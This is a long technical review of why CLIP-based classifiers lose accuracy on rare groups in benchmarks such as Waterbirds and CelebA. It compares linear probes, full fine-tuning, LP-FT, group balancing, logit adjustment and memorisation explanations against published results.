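Full fine-tuning gives lower worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification in five of the eight rows, but in all five the linear probe was already below zero-shot. When the training data contain no counterexamples, updating the encoder lowers this accuracy by at most 3.1 points beyond the probe's loss. When 5% of the training images are counterexamples, updating the encoder raises worst-group accuracy in every case.

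The largest of those gains, from 23.4% to 54.2% on the gender task, calls for some caution. The fine-tuned classifier's average accuracy is only 60.3%, and each group makes up a quarter of the test set. With a worst-group accuracy of 54.2%, the two stereotyped groups can average at most 66.4%. The classifier would be wrong on at least a third of the kinds of images that make up 95% of its training data, which is strange for plain training. The same set of results also lists another method with an average accuracy of 56.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 68.6%. The worst group can't score above the average, so at least one of those figures is wrong. The Waterbirds gains show no such problem.

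No published study appears to make this three-way comparison for CelebA, or for any of these group benchmarks when full fine-tuning starts from a randomly initialized classifier. Starting that way is more common, and theory predicts that it does the most damage.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

The theory comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022). Full fine-tuning usually adds a new classifier, called the head, to the pretrained encoder, with weights that start out random or zero. The head's first predictions have large errors, and gradient descent reduces them by changing the head and the encoder at once. These changes alter the features of inputs that resemble the training data more than those of other inputs. The head ends up fitted to the altered features and no longer matches those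 that changed little. The paper calls this feature distortion.

They analyse it in a two-layer linear network trained on squared error. With a single feature, the encoder is a vector *b*, the head is a number *v*, and

$$f(x)=v\,b^{\top}x,\qquad L=\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,\qquad \nabla_b L=2v\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

The gradient for *b* is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so training can't change *b* in any direction perpendicular to all of those inputs.

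A small example shows why that causes errors. Suppose the true rule is $y=x_1+x_2$, and pre-training has already found the ideal feature, *b* = (1, 1). In every training example $x_2$ happens to be zero. A probe keeps *b* fixed and learns *v* = 1, which is correct for all inputs, including those it has never met. Full fine-tuning from *v* = 0 increases *v* and $b_1$ together and leaves $b_2$ at 1. With very small steps, $b_1^2-v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops when $v\,b_1=1$. Solving the two equations gives

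$$v\approx 0.79,\qquad b_1\approx 1.27,\qquad f(x)\approx x_1+0.79\,x_2$$

The fine-tuned network fits the training data perfectly but underestimates the effect of $x_2$ by 21%. Its first feature weight grew too large, so the training error could reach zero before the head reached the correct value. The reasoning behind LP-FT is that if fine-tuning starts from the probe's solution instead, the training error is already zero and the weights don't change.

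For networks with many features, Kumar and colleagues prove that if the pretrained features are good enough and the head starts at random, fine-tuning's error on unfamiliar inputs stays above a fixed positive level throughout training, so stopping early doesn't help. As the pretrained features approach perfection, the probe's error on these inputs becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. On familiar inputs, fine-tuning has the lower error when the features have flaws because, unlike a probe, it can repair them.

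### Ten shifts between datasets

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions by training on six datasets and measuring accuracy on ten others that differed from them. One test used photographs after training on sketches, for example, and another used satellite images of Africa and Europe after training on North America. They used CLIP's ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and ResNet-50s with several kinds of pre-training elsewhere. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

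| Method | Same distribution as training | Shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than the probe on data like the training data and 7 points less accurate on shifted data. The probe did better on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, are re-creations of the original test sets, so their data is only slightly shifted. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, CLIP's ViT-B/16 scored 70.6% with a probe and 52.4% with full fine-tuning. Even when the shifted data was used to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1%.

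On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of images from subclasses seen in training by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of images from unseen subclasses by 0.0167. This difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than in the linear model, where features perpendicular to the training data don't move at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features about a twentieth as far, which fits the theory better, and it had the best accuracy on the shifted datasets.

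Whether fine-tuning or a linear probe does better also depends on the quality of the pretrained features. With an older, weaker model, fine-tuning was more accurate than the probe on the unseen Living-17 subclasses (71% vs. 66%).

### From new datasets to rare groups

These experiments compared accuracy between datasets and did not measure it by group. Extending the result to groups such as waterbirds on land or blond men requires a further argument, which has gaps.

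The rare groups in the standard version of Waterbirds do appear in training. A waterbird on land also combines a type of bird and a type of background that are each common in the training set. In the linear theory, fine-tuning adjusts the features of a combination of training inputs along with those of the inputs themselves, so the theory gives no clear reason to expect distortion here. The analogy with an unseen dataset is weaker still for CelebA, whose training set has 1,387 blond men.

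The versions with no counterexamples come closer to the theory's conditions, since the rare combinations never appear in training. But the theory's result for probes no longer applies, because it assumes training data varied enough to determine the head. When bird and background always match, a probe can go wrong even on perfect features. That would explain why Zaazou and Thomas's probes did so badly on these versions and why fine-tuning made so little further difference.

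Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning can lower accuracy on shifted datasets without clearly lowering it on rare groups. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and then classified Waterbirds with text prompts, without training on any Waterbirds images. With both encoders they tried, standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy by at least 6 points on ImageNet-R and at least 5 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNets misclassify. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 25.9% before fine-tuning and 27.1% after. Fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive loss instead gave 21.5%, a drop of less than two standard errors. Updating the encoder on a broad dataset therefore had little measurable effect on the worst group, though accuracy on that group started so low that it had limited room to fall.

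### Using the probe as a test

A linear probe doesn't change CLIP's features, so any drop in its accuracy must have a cause other than feature distortion. This rules out distortion as the cause of the CelebA results, where probes from four papers lost accuracy on frozen embeddings, and of most of the loss in the three-way comparison.

It is harder to infer the cause if a fully fine-tuned encoder scores below a probe on a rare group. Fine-tuning could have distorted the encoder's features, but the model could also have used its millions of extra trainable weights to memorise the few rare examples. Retraining the last layer can help show whether the problem is instead a badly weighted head. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) reports 68.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a ResNet-50 fully fine-tuned from ImageNet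 weights. Freezing the fine-tuned network and fitting a new last layer on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group, raised the score to 91.1%. On CelebA, the same step raised it from about 44% to 89%.

The fine-tuned features had therefore kept most of the information about birds and hair colour, and the network failed mainly because of how its last layer weighted them. Training the whole network with group DRO gave nearly the same accuracy, with 90.6% on Waterbirds and about 90% after the same retraining. These networks had no CLIP pre-training, so they had no zero-shot score to fall below, and fine-tuning may have done them less harm.

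The same procedure would work on CLIP. One could fine-tune an encoder on CelebA from a random head, freeze it, and fit one group-balanced probe on its embedding and another on the original embedding. If the probe on the fine-tuned embedding classified blond men less accurately, fine-tuning would have damaged the embedding. If the two probes were equally accurate on that group, the fine-tuned model's low accuracy on blond men would have to come from its head, and an ordinary probe can have the same fault.

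## Testing class and group imbalance as the cause

Probes do worst on the groups that are smallest in the training data. These groups are small partly because of class imbalance, as only 15% of the people in CelebA's training set are blond and only 23% of the birds in Waterbirds are waterbirds. The groups within those classes are also imbalanced, as few of the blond people are men and few of the waterbirds are on land. Anyone with class labels can balance the classes, but balancing the groups also requires labels for gender or background, or good guesses at them.

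### Measuring both imbalances in log-odds

Log-odds put the two imbalances on one scale. The log-odds of "blond" in a set of images is the natural logarithm of the number of blond people divided by the number of everyone else. Zero means equal numbers, and a negative value means that blond people are the minority. In CelebA's training set, the values for everyone, for men and for women are

$$\ln\frac{24{,}267}{138{,}503}=-1.74,\qquad \ln\frac{1{,}387}{66{,}874}=-3.88,\qquad \ln\frac{22{,}880}{71{,}629}=-1.14$$

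Balancing the classes multiplies the ratio of blond to non-blond people by the same factor for men and women, which adds 1.74 to the log-odds of "blond" for each group. The table shows the effect on both benchmarks, using the log-odds of "blond" for CelebA and "waterbird" for Waterbirds.

| Images | Original | Classes balanced | Groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, men | −3.88 | −2.13 | 0 |
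| CelebA, women | −1.14 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, on land | −4.13 | −2.94 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, on water | +1.75 | +2.94 | 0 |

In CelebA, non-blond men outnumber blond men 48 to 1, a ratio whose natural log is 3.88. Class imbalance accounts for 1.74 of that, or 45%, and balancing the classes reduces the ratio to 8 to 1. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds 62 to 1 on land backgrounds, a ratio whose natural log is 4.13. Class imbalance accounts for 1.20 of that, or 29%, and balancing the classes reduces the ratio to 19 to 1.

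On Waterbirds, balancing the classes also worsens the imbalance for landbirds on water. Waterbirds outnumber them about 6 to 1 in the original data and 19 to 1 after balancing, which leaves the two rare groups equally outnumbered.

### When a probe learns the odds

Suppose an image's embedding *u* clearly shows the person's gender *a*. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that this person is blond are then

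$$\ln\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid u)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid u)}=\ln\frac{p(u\mid\text{blond},a)}{p(u\mid\text{not blond},a)}+\ln\frac{n_{\text{blond},a}}{n_{\text{not blond},a}}$$

The first term on the right is the evidence from the image, and the second is the log-odds from the training counts. Average cross-entropy is lowest when a classifier's probabilities match the true ones, so a well-fitted probe learns both terms, which it can do by putting some weight on the direction that separates men from women. Every man's score for "blond" then starts at −3.88, and the probe labels him blond only if the evidence for blond hair is at least 48 times as strong as the evidence against it.

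That penalty improves average accuracy if new images have the same proportions as the training data. The zero-shot classifier doesn't have it, because its weights come from text rather than from these counts. Its prompts may bias it, but that bias doesn't depend on the number of blond men in CelebA. Imbalance could therefore explain both why a probe does badly on blond men and why it does worse on them than zero-shot classification.

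Class and group counts matter less if a flat boundary can separate the training classes perfectly. In that case, long training without a weight penalty leads to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary leaves the widest possible gap between the classes and depends only on the images nearest to it. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) points out that plain and reweighted training then end at the same classifier. Reweighting would therefore have no effect, although removing images still could.

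CelebA has 159 training images for each dimension of the ResNet-50 embedding, and its plain probes misclassify about 5% of people, so its classes almost certainly overlap. Waterbirds has fewer than five images per dimension, and perfect separation is possible. Even on Waterbirds, training may stop far short of the maximum-margin classifier. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained last layers on Waterbirds, CelebA and a text benchmark for ten times the usual number of steps, and none had converged to it. The log-odds should still be a better guide to CelebA than to Waterbirds.

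### Group-balanced probes on CLIP embeddings

If imbalance causes the failure, balancing the groups should remove it. Dai and Joshi tested this with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits only the last linear layer and makes every group count equally. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Encoder | Plain probe | Group-balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|
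| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 61.4 / 96.6 | 80.4 / 94.2 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 72.3 / 97.8 | 85.7 / 97.5 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 38.9 / 95.3 | 89.8 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 47.2 / 94.8 | 89.4 / 90.7 |

On CelebA, balancing raises worst-group accuracy by 42 to 51 points and lowers average accuracy by about 4 points. Both balanced probes beat every zero-shot score published for their encoder, including those with edited prompts. Dai and Joshi also fitted group-balanced probes for 29 CelebA attributes that correlate with gender, and more than 25 of them had worst-group accuracy above 75%.

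The balanced and plain probes may differ in the images they were trained on as well as in their weighting, because DFR usually takes its balanced sample from the validation set.

Zhang and Ré got a similar result on CelebA without group labels for training. They guessed the groups by splitting each class into images that zero-shot classification got right and images it got wrong, then balanced them. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy rose from 11.9% for the plain probe to 76.9% when they dropped images from the larger groups and 89.6% when they repeated images from the smaller ones. With ViT-L/14, it rose from 28.3% to 76.3% and 83.7%, respectively.

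The same procedure did not improve on the plain probe on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. The balanced probes scored 51.9% and 65.9%, and the plain probe scored 65.9%. The group guesses were probably poor, because a similar ViT's zero-shot classifier got many waterbirds wrong on both land and water backgrounds. Its mistakes therefore don't identify the waterbirds on land.

On MetaShift, where the gap was small to begin with, using true group labels may not close it completely. With ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 83.1% for DFR, 75.4% for the plain probe and 86.2% for zero-shot classification. The remaining difference of 3.1 points corresponds to two photographs of outdoor cats.

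### Whether the odds are large enough

The CelebA results also allow a rough check on size. Dai and Joshi's balanced probes score 89% to 90% on the worst group and 91% on average, so their accuracy must be similar across groups. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1.25 for blond people and −1.25 for everyone else. A boundary at zero then classifies 89% of each group correctly. In this model, the evidence term for a score *s* is 2.5*s*, so log-odds of −3.88 move the boundary for men to 3.88 / 2.5 = 1.55, which is above the blond men's average of 1.25.

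The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent. The last column weights the groups by their original shares.

| Training data | Blond men | Blond women | Women, not blond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38 | 79 | 96 | 94 |
| Classes balanced | 65 | 93 | 84 | 91 |
| Men and women balanced within each class | 71 | 71 | 97 | 93 |
| All four groups balanced | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |

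For the original data, the model predicts 38% accuracy on blond men and 94% on average. Dai and Joshi's plain probes scored 38.9% and 95.3% with ResNet-50, and 47.2% and 94.8% with ViT-L/14. The calculation used nothing from the plain probes, so the agreement is evidence that the training odds are large enough to account for these two failures.

The effects of class and group imbalance are not large enough to explain all of the low probe scores. Two other plain ResNet-50 probes scored 11.9% and 13.1% on blond men, at least 25 points below the model, even though one of them has a balanced counterpart that scored 89.6%. Something in how those two probes were trained must have lowered their accuracy further.

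The model can't be checked the same way on Waterbirds. The balanced ResNet-50 probe scores 80.4% on the worst group and 94.2% on average there, so a single distance between the classes doesn't describe all the groups.

### Logit adjustment

Instead of changing the data, Zhu and colleagues changed the loss. Their probe has one score for each group, $h_g(u)=w_g^{\top}u$. During training, they add the logarithm of the group's share of the training data, $\beta_g$:

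$$\ell=-\ln\frac{\exp\big(h_g(u)+\tau\ln\beta_g\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big(h_{g'}(u)+\tau\ln\beta_{g'}\big)}$$

Here *g* is the image's own group, and $\tau$ (not CLIP's temperature) sets the strength of the correction. At $\tau=1$, the added term accounts for the group frequencies, so the weights don't have to learn them. With CelebA's true groups, the term is −4.77 for blond men and −0.89 for men who aren't blond. The difference, −3.88, is exactly the log-odds that a plain probe learns for men.

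After training, they drop the added term and sum the weight vectors of the groups in each class. The result is an ordinary linear probe with one weight vector per class.

The aim is to minimise balanced group error, the average of the groups' error rates with each group counted equally. By Bayes' rule, an embedding *u* is as common within group *g* as $P(g\mid u)/\beta_g$ indicates, up to a factor that is the same for all groups. The best choice for that image is therefore the class *y* with the largest

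$$\sum_{g\in y}\frac{P(g\mid u)}{\beta_g}\;\propto\;\sum_{g\in y}\exp\big(h_g(u)\big)$$

where the second expression holds for a well-fitted probe at $\tau=1$. Zhu and colleagues add up the scores $h_g$ rather than their exponentials, which keeps the classifier linear, and they present this as the optimal rule.

The two rules agree if the image favours one class by the same amount whichever attribute value one assumes, but they can disagree otherwise. If the exponentials of the scores are 4 and 0.1 for the two blond groups and 1 and 1 for the others, the exact rule predicts "blond", because 4 + 0.1 is more than 1 + 1. The rule that adds the scores predicts "not blond", because adding scores is equivalent to multiplying their exponentials, and 4 × 0.1 is less than 1 × 1. The method therefore approximates the optimal classifier. It also targets an average over groups, which doesn't guarantee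 the highest possible worst-group accuracy.

### What the frequency term adds

Zhu and colleagues also trained without group labels. They removed the directions of the class prompts from the embeddings and trained a linear classifier on what was left, which pushed it to rely on cues such as the background. In each class, they then treated the images this classifier got wrong as the minority group. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, this procedure identified 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land (80.4%), compared with 26 (46.4%) when using zero-shot mistakes instead.

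They then added the parts of the method one at a time. These are the worst-group accuracies with ResNet-50, in per cent:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | 7.9 | 11.9 | 75.4 |
| Inferred groups, no frequency term | 54.4 | 29.4 | 86.2 |
| Logit adjustment, groups inferred without removing prompt directions | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Logit adjustment, full method | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
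| Logit adjustment, true groups | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

The rise from the first row exaggerates the benefit on Waterbirds, because the 7.9% probe was probably under-trained. The second and fourth rows make a better comparison because both use the full inference procedure and one score per group, but only the fourth includes the group frequencies. Adding the frequencies raises worst-group accuracy by 61.7 points on CelebA, 29.9 on Waterbirds and 4.6 on MetaShift.

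The order of those gains fits the odds explanation. Without the frequency term, each group's score includes the logarithm of that group's share. Summing the scores by class then gives every image the same bias, the mean of the log-odds for the two attribute values. With true groups, this bias would be −2.51 on CelebA, −1.19 on Waterbirds and −0.49 on MetaShift. The gain from the correction increases with the size of the remaining bias, from MetaShift to CelebA, but these values are approximate because the groups are inferred, and three benchmarks are a small sample.

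Zhu and colleagues also varied $\tau$ from 0 to 2. Average accuracy fell steadily as $\tau$ rose, while worst-group accuracy peaked at $\tau = 1.2$ on Waterbirds, 1.0 on CelebA and 0.9 on MetaShift. If logit adjustment worked only by pushing predictions towards rare groups, we wouldn't particularly expect the best adjustment to be close to the actual log frequencies.

### Why averaging two weak classifiers works on CelebA

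WiSE-FT, the weighted average of the zero-shot classifier and the plain probe, leaves the training data and the loss alone. For linear classifiers, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores:

$$f_\alpha(u)=(1-\alpha)\,f_{\text{zero-shot}}(u)+\alpha\,f_{\text{probe}}(u)$$

In Zhang and Ré's CelebA experiment with ResNet-50, the mix had a worst-group accuracy of 85.6%. Its two components, which make opposite mistakes, had 74.0% and 11.9%.

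To see how the mistakes cancel, take the model above and give the zero-shot classifier a bias of +1.5 towards "blond" for everyone, which leaves it right about 74% of the people who aren't blond. The probe has biases of −3.88 for men and −1.14 for women. Assume that both classifiers read hair colour equally well and on the same scale. With $\alpha=0.4$, the biases become

$$0.6\times1.5-0.4\times3.88=-0.65,\qquad 0.6\times1.5-0.4\times1.14=+0.44$$

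for men and women respectively. The evidence from the hair keeps its full strength, since both classifiers contribute it, while most of the bias cancels. Accuracy is then 84% for blond men and 86% for women who aren't blond, so the mix beats both of its components on the worst group.

Mixing the probe with the zero-shot classifier helps only when the two make mistakes in opposite directions, which they rarely do on the other benchmarks with a misleading attribute. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the WiSE-FT scores are identical to the plain probe's, so the selected mix was probably all probe. On MetaShift with ResNet-50, they are identical to the zero-shot scores. The CelebA result still shows that much of the plain probe's failure there is a bias against "blond" that a second classifier can offset, and that the probe can still recognise blond hair on men.

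### Balancing only the classes

All the corrections on CLIP embeddings so far use true or guessed group labels, or a second classifier. The evidence on balancing classes alone comes from networks other than CLIP.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trained all layers of ResNet-50 models, starting from ImageNet weights. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over five runs.

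| Training data | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 |
| Classes balanced by reweighting | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 |
| Classes balanced by dropping images | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 |
| Groups balanced by reweighting | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 |
| Groups balanced by dropping images | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 |

Class balancing changed worst-group accuracy by at most about 3 points, and in one case lowered it. Group balancing raised it by 2 to 6 points. Neither had much room to help, because tuning had already brought plain training to 79.7% on CelebA, far above the 41% to 44% that other researchers measured for plain ResNet-50s.

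LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found larger effects from class balancing in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, where they trained ImageNet models without early stopping. On CelebA, dropping non-blond images until the classes were equal worked best, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. On Waterbirds, dropping landbirds to match the number of waterbirds gave lower worst-group accuracy than plain training. They attribute this to the loss of images of landbirds on water, which fell from 184 to about 56.

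The log-odds are consistent with this, since class balancing makes landbirds on water more of a minority. But they can't fully explain the results. Repeating images from the smaller class produces the same odds as dropping images from the larger one, yet LaBonte and colleagues found that the two methods performed very differently. Repetition reached 79.9% on Waterbirds, where dropping images did harm. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with repetition, which they attribute to overfitting to the few blond men. The number of distinct images therefore matters as well as their proportions.

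*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports a more favourable result for class balancing. Averaged over four benchmarks, retraining the last layer on held-out data reached 76% of DFR's worst-group accuracy without class balancing and 94% with it. Class balancing would therefore close three quarters of the gap to DFR without any group labels for training.

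The Waterbirds part of that result, however, tests class and group balancing together. Hill and colleagues note that the held-out images came from the validation set, where each class is split evenly between land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. They instead held out part of the Waterbirds training set, so that on all four benchmarks the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data. Retraining without class balancing then gave no clear improvement over plain training on any of them.

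Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, also corrected networks after training, but by group. They either retrained the last layer after dropping images from the dominant groups or set a separate decision threshold for each attribute value. Their evidence bears more on the mechanism than on class balancing. With standard training, their networks' scores shifted consistently between groups, as expected when a classifier has learned the odds.

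None of these studies used frozen CLIP embeddings. LaBonte and colleagues came closest by training only the last layer of ImageNet ResNets on Waterbirds, where larger networks helped the worst group more when classes were balanced. Zhu and colleagues did combine CLIP embeddings with logit adjustment for classes alone, in the classifier they used to infer groups. It still misclassified 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but they had removed the class-prompt directions to make it fail on such images.

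The missing experiment, which is easy to run, would compare probes fitted to the same CelebA embeddings with the original data, with balanced classes, with men and women balanced within each class, and with all four groups balanced. The simple model predicts about 65% accuracy on blond men when the classes are balanced. Accuracy near 89% would mean that group imbalance does little harm once the classes are balanced.

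### Whether a successful correction identifies the cause

The high scores of group-balanced probes are weaker evidence that imbalance caused the bias than they first appear, because a correction can work without addressing the cause. Shifting the boundary towards "blond" would help any probe that underpredicts it, whether the bias came from the training counts or from a poor choice of learning rate. WiSE-FT helps on CelebA without changing the training counts. Holstege and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy on two image benchmarks by whitening the representations, which also leaves the counts unchanged.

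Deliberately producing a drop in worst-group accuracy is better evidence of its cause than removing one. Hill and colleagues kept the classes balanced and the total amount of data fixed, and varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups. Retraining the last layer on held-out data raised worst-group accuracy when the groups in those data were better balanced than in the original training data, and lowered it when they were worse balanced. Because the classes stayed equal, class imbalance can't explain the change. The networks were ImageNet ResNets and BERT, a language model, so the experiment supports group imbalance as a cause in general but doesn't measure the size of its effect for CLIP.

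A version of the same test exists for CLIP. Petryk and colleagues built a Waterbirds training set without counterexamples that has almost the same share of waterbirds as the standard one (1,101 of 4,795 images rather than 1,113). Their probe did better than zero-shot classification when trained on the standard set, but worse when trained on this one. Group imbalance can therefore cause the drop by itself, at least at this extreme. But without counterexamples, the labels also no longer distinguish birds from backgrounds, which is a more serious problem than having few counterexamples.

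The main evidence against imbalance as a complete explanation is that results vary widely even when the counts are the same. Plain ResNet-50 probes on CelebA range from 11.9% to 38.9%, and Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% with a fully trained network on the original data. The case for the odds as the main cause is still strong on CelebA, because they predict roughly the size of the failure in Dai and Joshi's probes and the best correction is close to the actual group frequencies. On Waterbirds, the odds explain why waterbirds on land are a difficult group for a probe, but not why one ResNet-50 probe scored 29 points below zero-shot classification while another, trained on the same 4,795 images, scored 25 points above it.

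## Testing small-sample overfitting as the cause

A linear classifier with enough dimensions can memorise an unusual training image, classifying it correctly from details found only in that image, such as the shape of one branch. This is a form of overfitting. Once a probe has memorised its few training images of waterbirds on land, learning what sets waterbirds apart would barely reduce its training loss, so it gets those images right and new ones wrong. Memorisation should fade as the training set grows, but the bias from group imbalance would persist if the groups stayed in the same proportions.

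### Why memorising can cost less than learning

The standard account comes from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. A simplified version of its linear model shows the mechanism. Each image has a core feature equal to its class (+1 or −1), a background feature equal to +γ or −γ, and a noise vector of squared length *s*² unique to that image. With many noise dimensions, the noise vectors of different images are nearly perpendicular. Suppose training ends at the maximum-margin classifier, which is the classifier with the smallest squared weight length among those that give every training image a score of at least 1 for its own class.

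Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, so the squared length is 1. Using the background takes a weight of only 1/γ, but each exception then scores −1 and needs a correction of 2. Weights along the exception's own noise vector can supply this correction at a cost of 4/*s*², with almost no effect on other images. With *m* exceptions, the total is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}+\frac{4m}{s^2}$$

Memorising has the advantage over learning the core feature when this total is below 1, so a strong background feature and few exceptions both favour memorising. With γ = 5 and *s*² = 400, the values in a simulation by Holstege and colleagues, the two strategies are equal at 96 exceptions.

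A mixture can need smaller weights than either strategy alone. For 900 typical images and 100 exceptions, the mixture with the smallest weights takes 0.48 of each score from the core feature, 0.41 from the background, and the rest from the noise. Every training image then scores 1, but a new typical image scores 0.89 and a new exception only 0.07, so a small disturbance can cause the probe to misclassify the exception.

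### Experiments with larger models

The 2020 paper tested the idea by increasing model size while giving the rare groups extra weight in the loss. For CelebA, the models were ResNets of different widths. For Waterbirds, they were logistic regressions on varying numbers of random features computed from a frozen ResNet's output, so they closely resemble a linear probe. The best small models had worst-group test errors of 25.6% on CelebA and 26.6% on Waterbirds. Models large enough to fit every training image had worst-group test errors above 60% on CelebA and of at least 42.4% on Waterbirds.

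Those results don't apply directly to a plain probe, because they depend on the extra weight. With plain average loss, worst-group error was high at every model size. Pham, Chan and colleagues later studied plain training across several kinds of network in *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization*. They found that larger models did not reduce worst-group performance and sometimes improved it.

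*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) separates the effect of the spurious attribute from that of memorisation. It proves that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier trained on plain average loss ends up using only the core feature if images have no noise of their own. With enough such noise and a strong enough spurious feature, the classifier gets every training image right but classifies nearly all new images by the spurious attribute.

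### Counting images and dimensions

A ResNet-50 probe has 1,024 dimensions, enough to correct for each of the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds separately. CelebA's 1,387 blond men outnumber the dimensions, and the probe must also fit 161,383 other portraits with the same weights.

Least-squares regression, which is easier to analyse than a logistic probe, gives a measure of how much room each benchmark leaves. Let *U* be the matrix of training embeddings, with one row per image. The pull of image *i*, which statisticians call its leverage, is the amount by which its fitted score changes when its own label changes by one unit:

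$$h_i=u_i^{\top}(U^{\top}U)^{-1}u_i,\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i=\frac{p}{n}$$

Here *p* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of training images. The table compares the average pull with the published changes in worst-group accuracy from zero-shot classification to a ResNet-50 probe. The results for BAR and MetaShift come from Zhu and colleagues, and those for CelebA come from Zhang and Ré. For Waterbirds, the drop comes from Zhang and Ré and the gain from Dai and Joshi.

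| Benchmark | Training images | Images per dimension | Average pull | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 1,797 | 1.8 | 57% | −19.5 |
| MetaShift | 1,820 | 1.8 | 56% | −10.8 |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4.7 | 21% | −28.7, +25.2 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 159 | 0.6% | −62.1 |

If overfitting were the main cause, the largest drops in worst-group accuracy should occur where images are scarcest. But the drop that is largest, and best reproduced by other researchers, is on CelebA, where a single portrait has almost no influence on its own score. Overfitting remains plausible on BAR, which has only three unusual throwing photographs for training. Even there, the ViT-L/14 probe did no worse than zero-shot classification, although it had only 2.3 images for each of the embedding's 768 dimensions.

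### The missing training accuracies

If overfitting is the cause, accuracy should be high on the rare group's training images and low on its test images. If the cause is imbalance or under-training, accuracy should be low on both. No paper on CLIP probes appears to report training accuracy by group, although it takes only seconds to compute once a probe is trained.

Least squares also indicates how large a gap to expect. Code the two classes as $y_i=+1$ and −1, let $s_i$ be the fitted score of training image *i*, and let $s_{-i}$ be its score from a probe trained without it. Then

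$$y_i-s_i=(1-h_i)\,(y_i-s_{-i})$$

If the probe would misclassify a positive-class image without training on it, training on it corrects the error only when $s_{-i}$ lies between $-h_i/(1-h_i)$ and zero. At the average pull, the lower limit is −0.27 on Waterbirds, so memorisation could correct the training predictions for many moderately misclassified waterbirds on land. On CelebA the limit is −0.006, so memorisation would correct the predictions only for blond men almost exactly on the decision boundary.

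Unusual images influence the fit more than average. Logistic regression widens this gap, because images it already classifies confidently have little influence. But even ten times the average influence would be only about 6% on CelebA, so plain CelebA probes should be about as inaccurate on the blond men they trained on as on new ones. Training accuracy near 100% on that group would refute this argument.

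On Waterbirds, the same measurement would help explain Zhang and Ré's 7.9%. An under-trained probe should correctly classify roughly four or five of the 56 training waterbirds on land, while a probe that had memorised them should get nearly all of them right.

There is evidence of memorisation in networks trained end to end. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a model's confidence in each Waterbirds training image depended on having trained on that image, and found greater dependence for the rare groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) tested the effect of disturbing the few neurons with the largest gradients or weights in trained networks. In one Waterbirds test, disturbing a single neuron lowered training accuracy by 8.9 and 6.1 points on the two rare groups, while accuracy on the common groups changed by +1.3 and −0.2 points. A CLIP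 probe has much less capacity to memorise because only its last layer trains on the benchmark's labels.

Hill and colleagues provide some evidence that memorisation in the last layer isn't the main problem, even in fully trained networks. Refitting that layer on held-out data without rebalancing gave no clear gain, though it should have helped if memorisation were the main problem. With the amount of data and the group balance controlled, worst-group accuracy before and after refitting had a correlation above 0.9 on both Waterbirds and CivilComments.

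### Small samples that work well

Group-balanced probes are the best evidence that a small sample doesn't by itself cause the failure. They usually train on a balanced sample of the validation images, which can be at most four times the size of the smallest group, or 532 images on Waterbirds and 728 on CelebA. Both samples have fewer images than a CLIP ResNet-50 embedding has dimensions (1,024), so a probe on these embeddings could almost certainly fit any labels perfectly.

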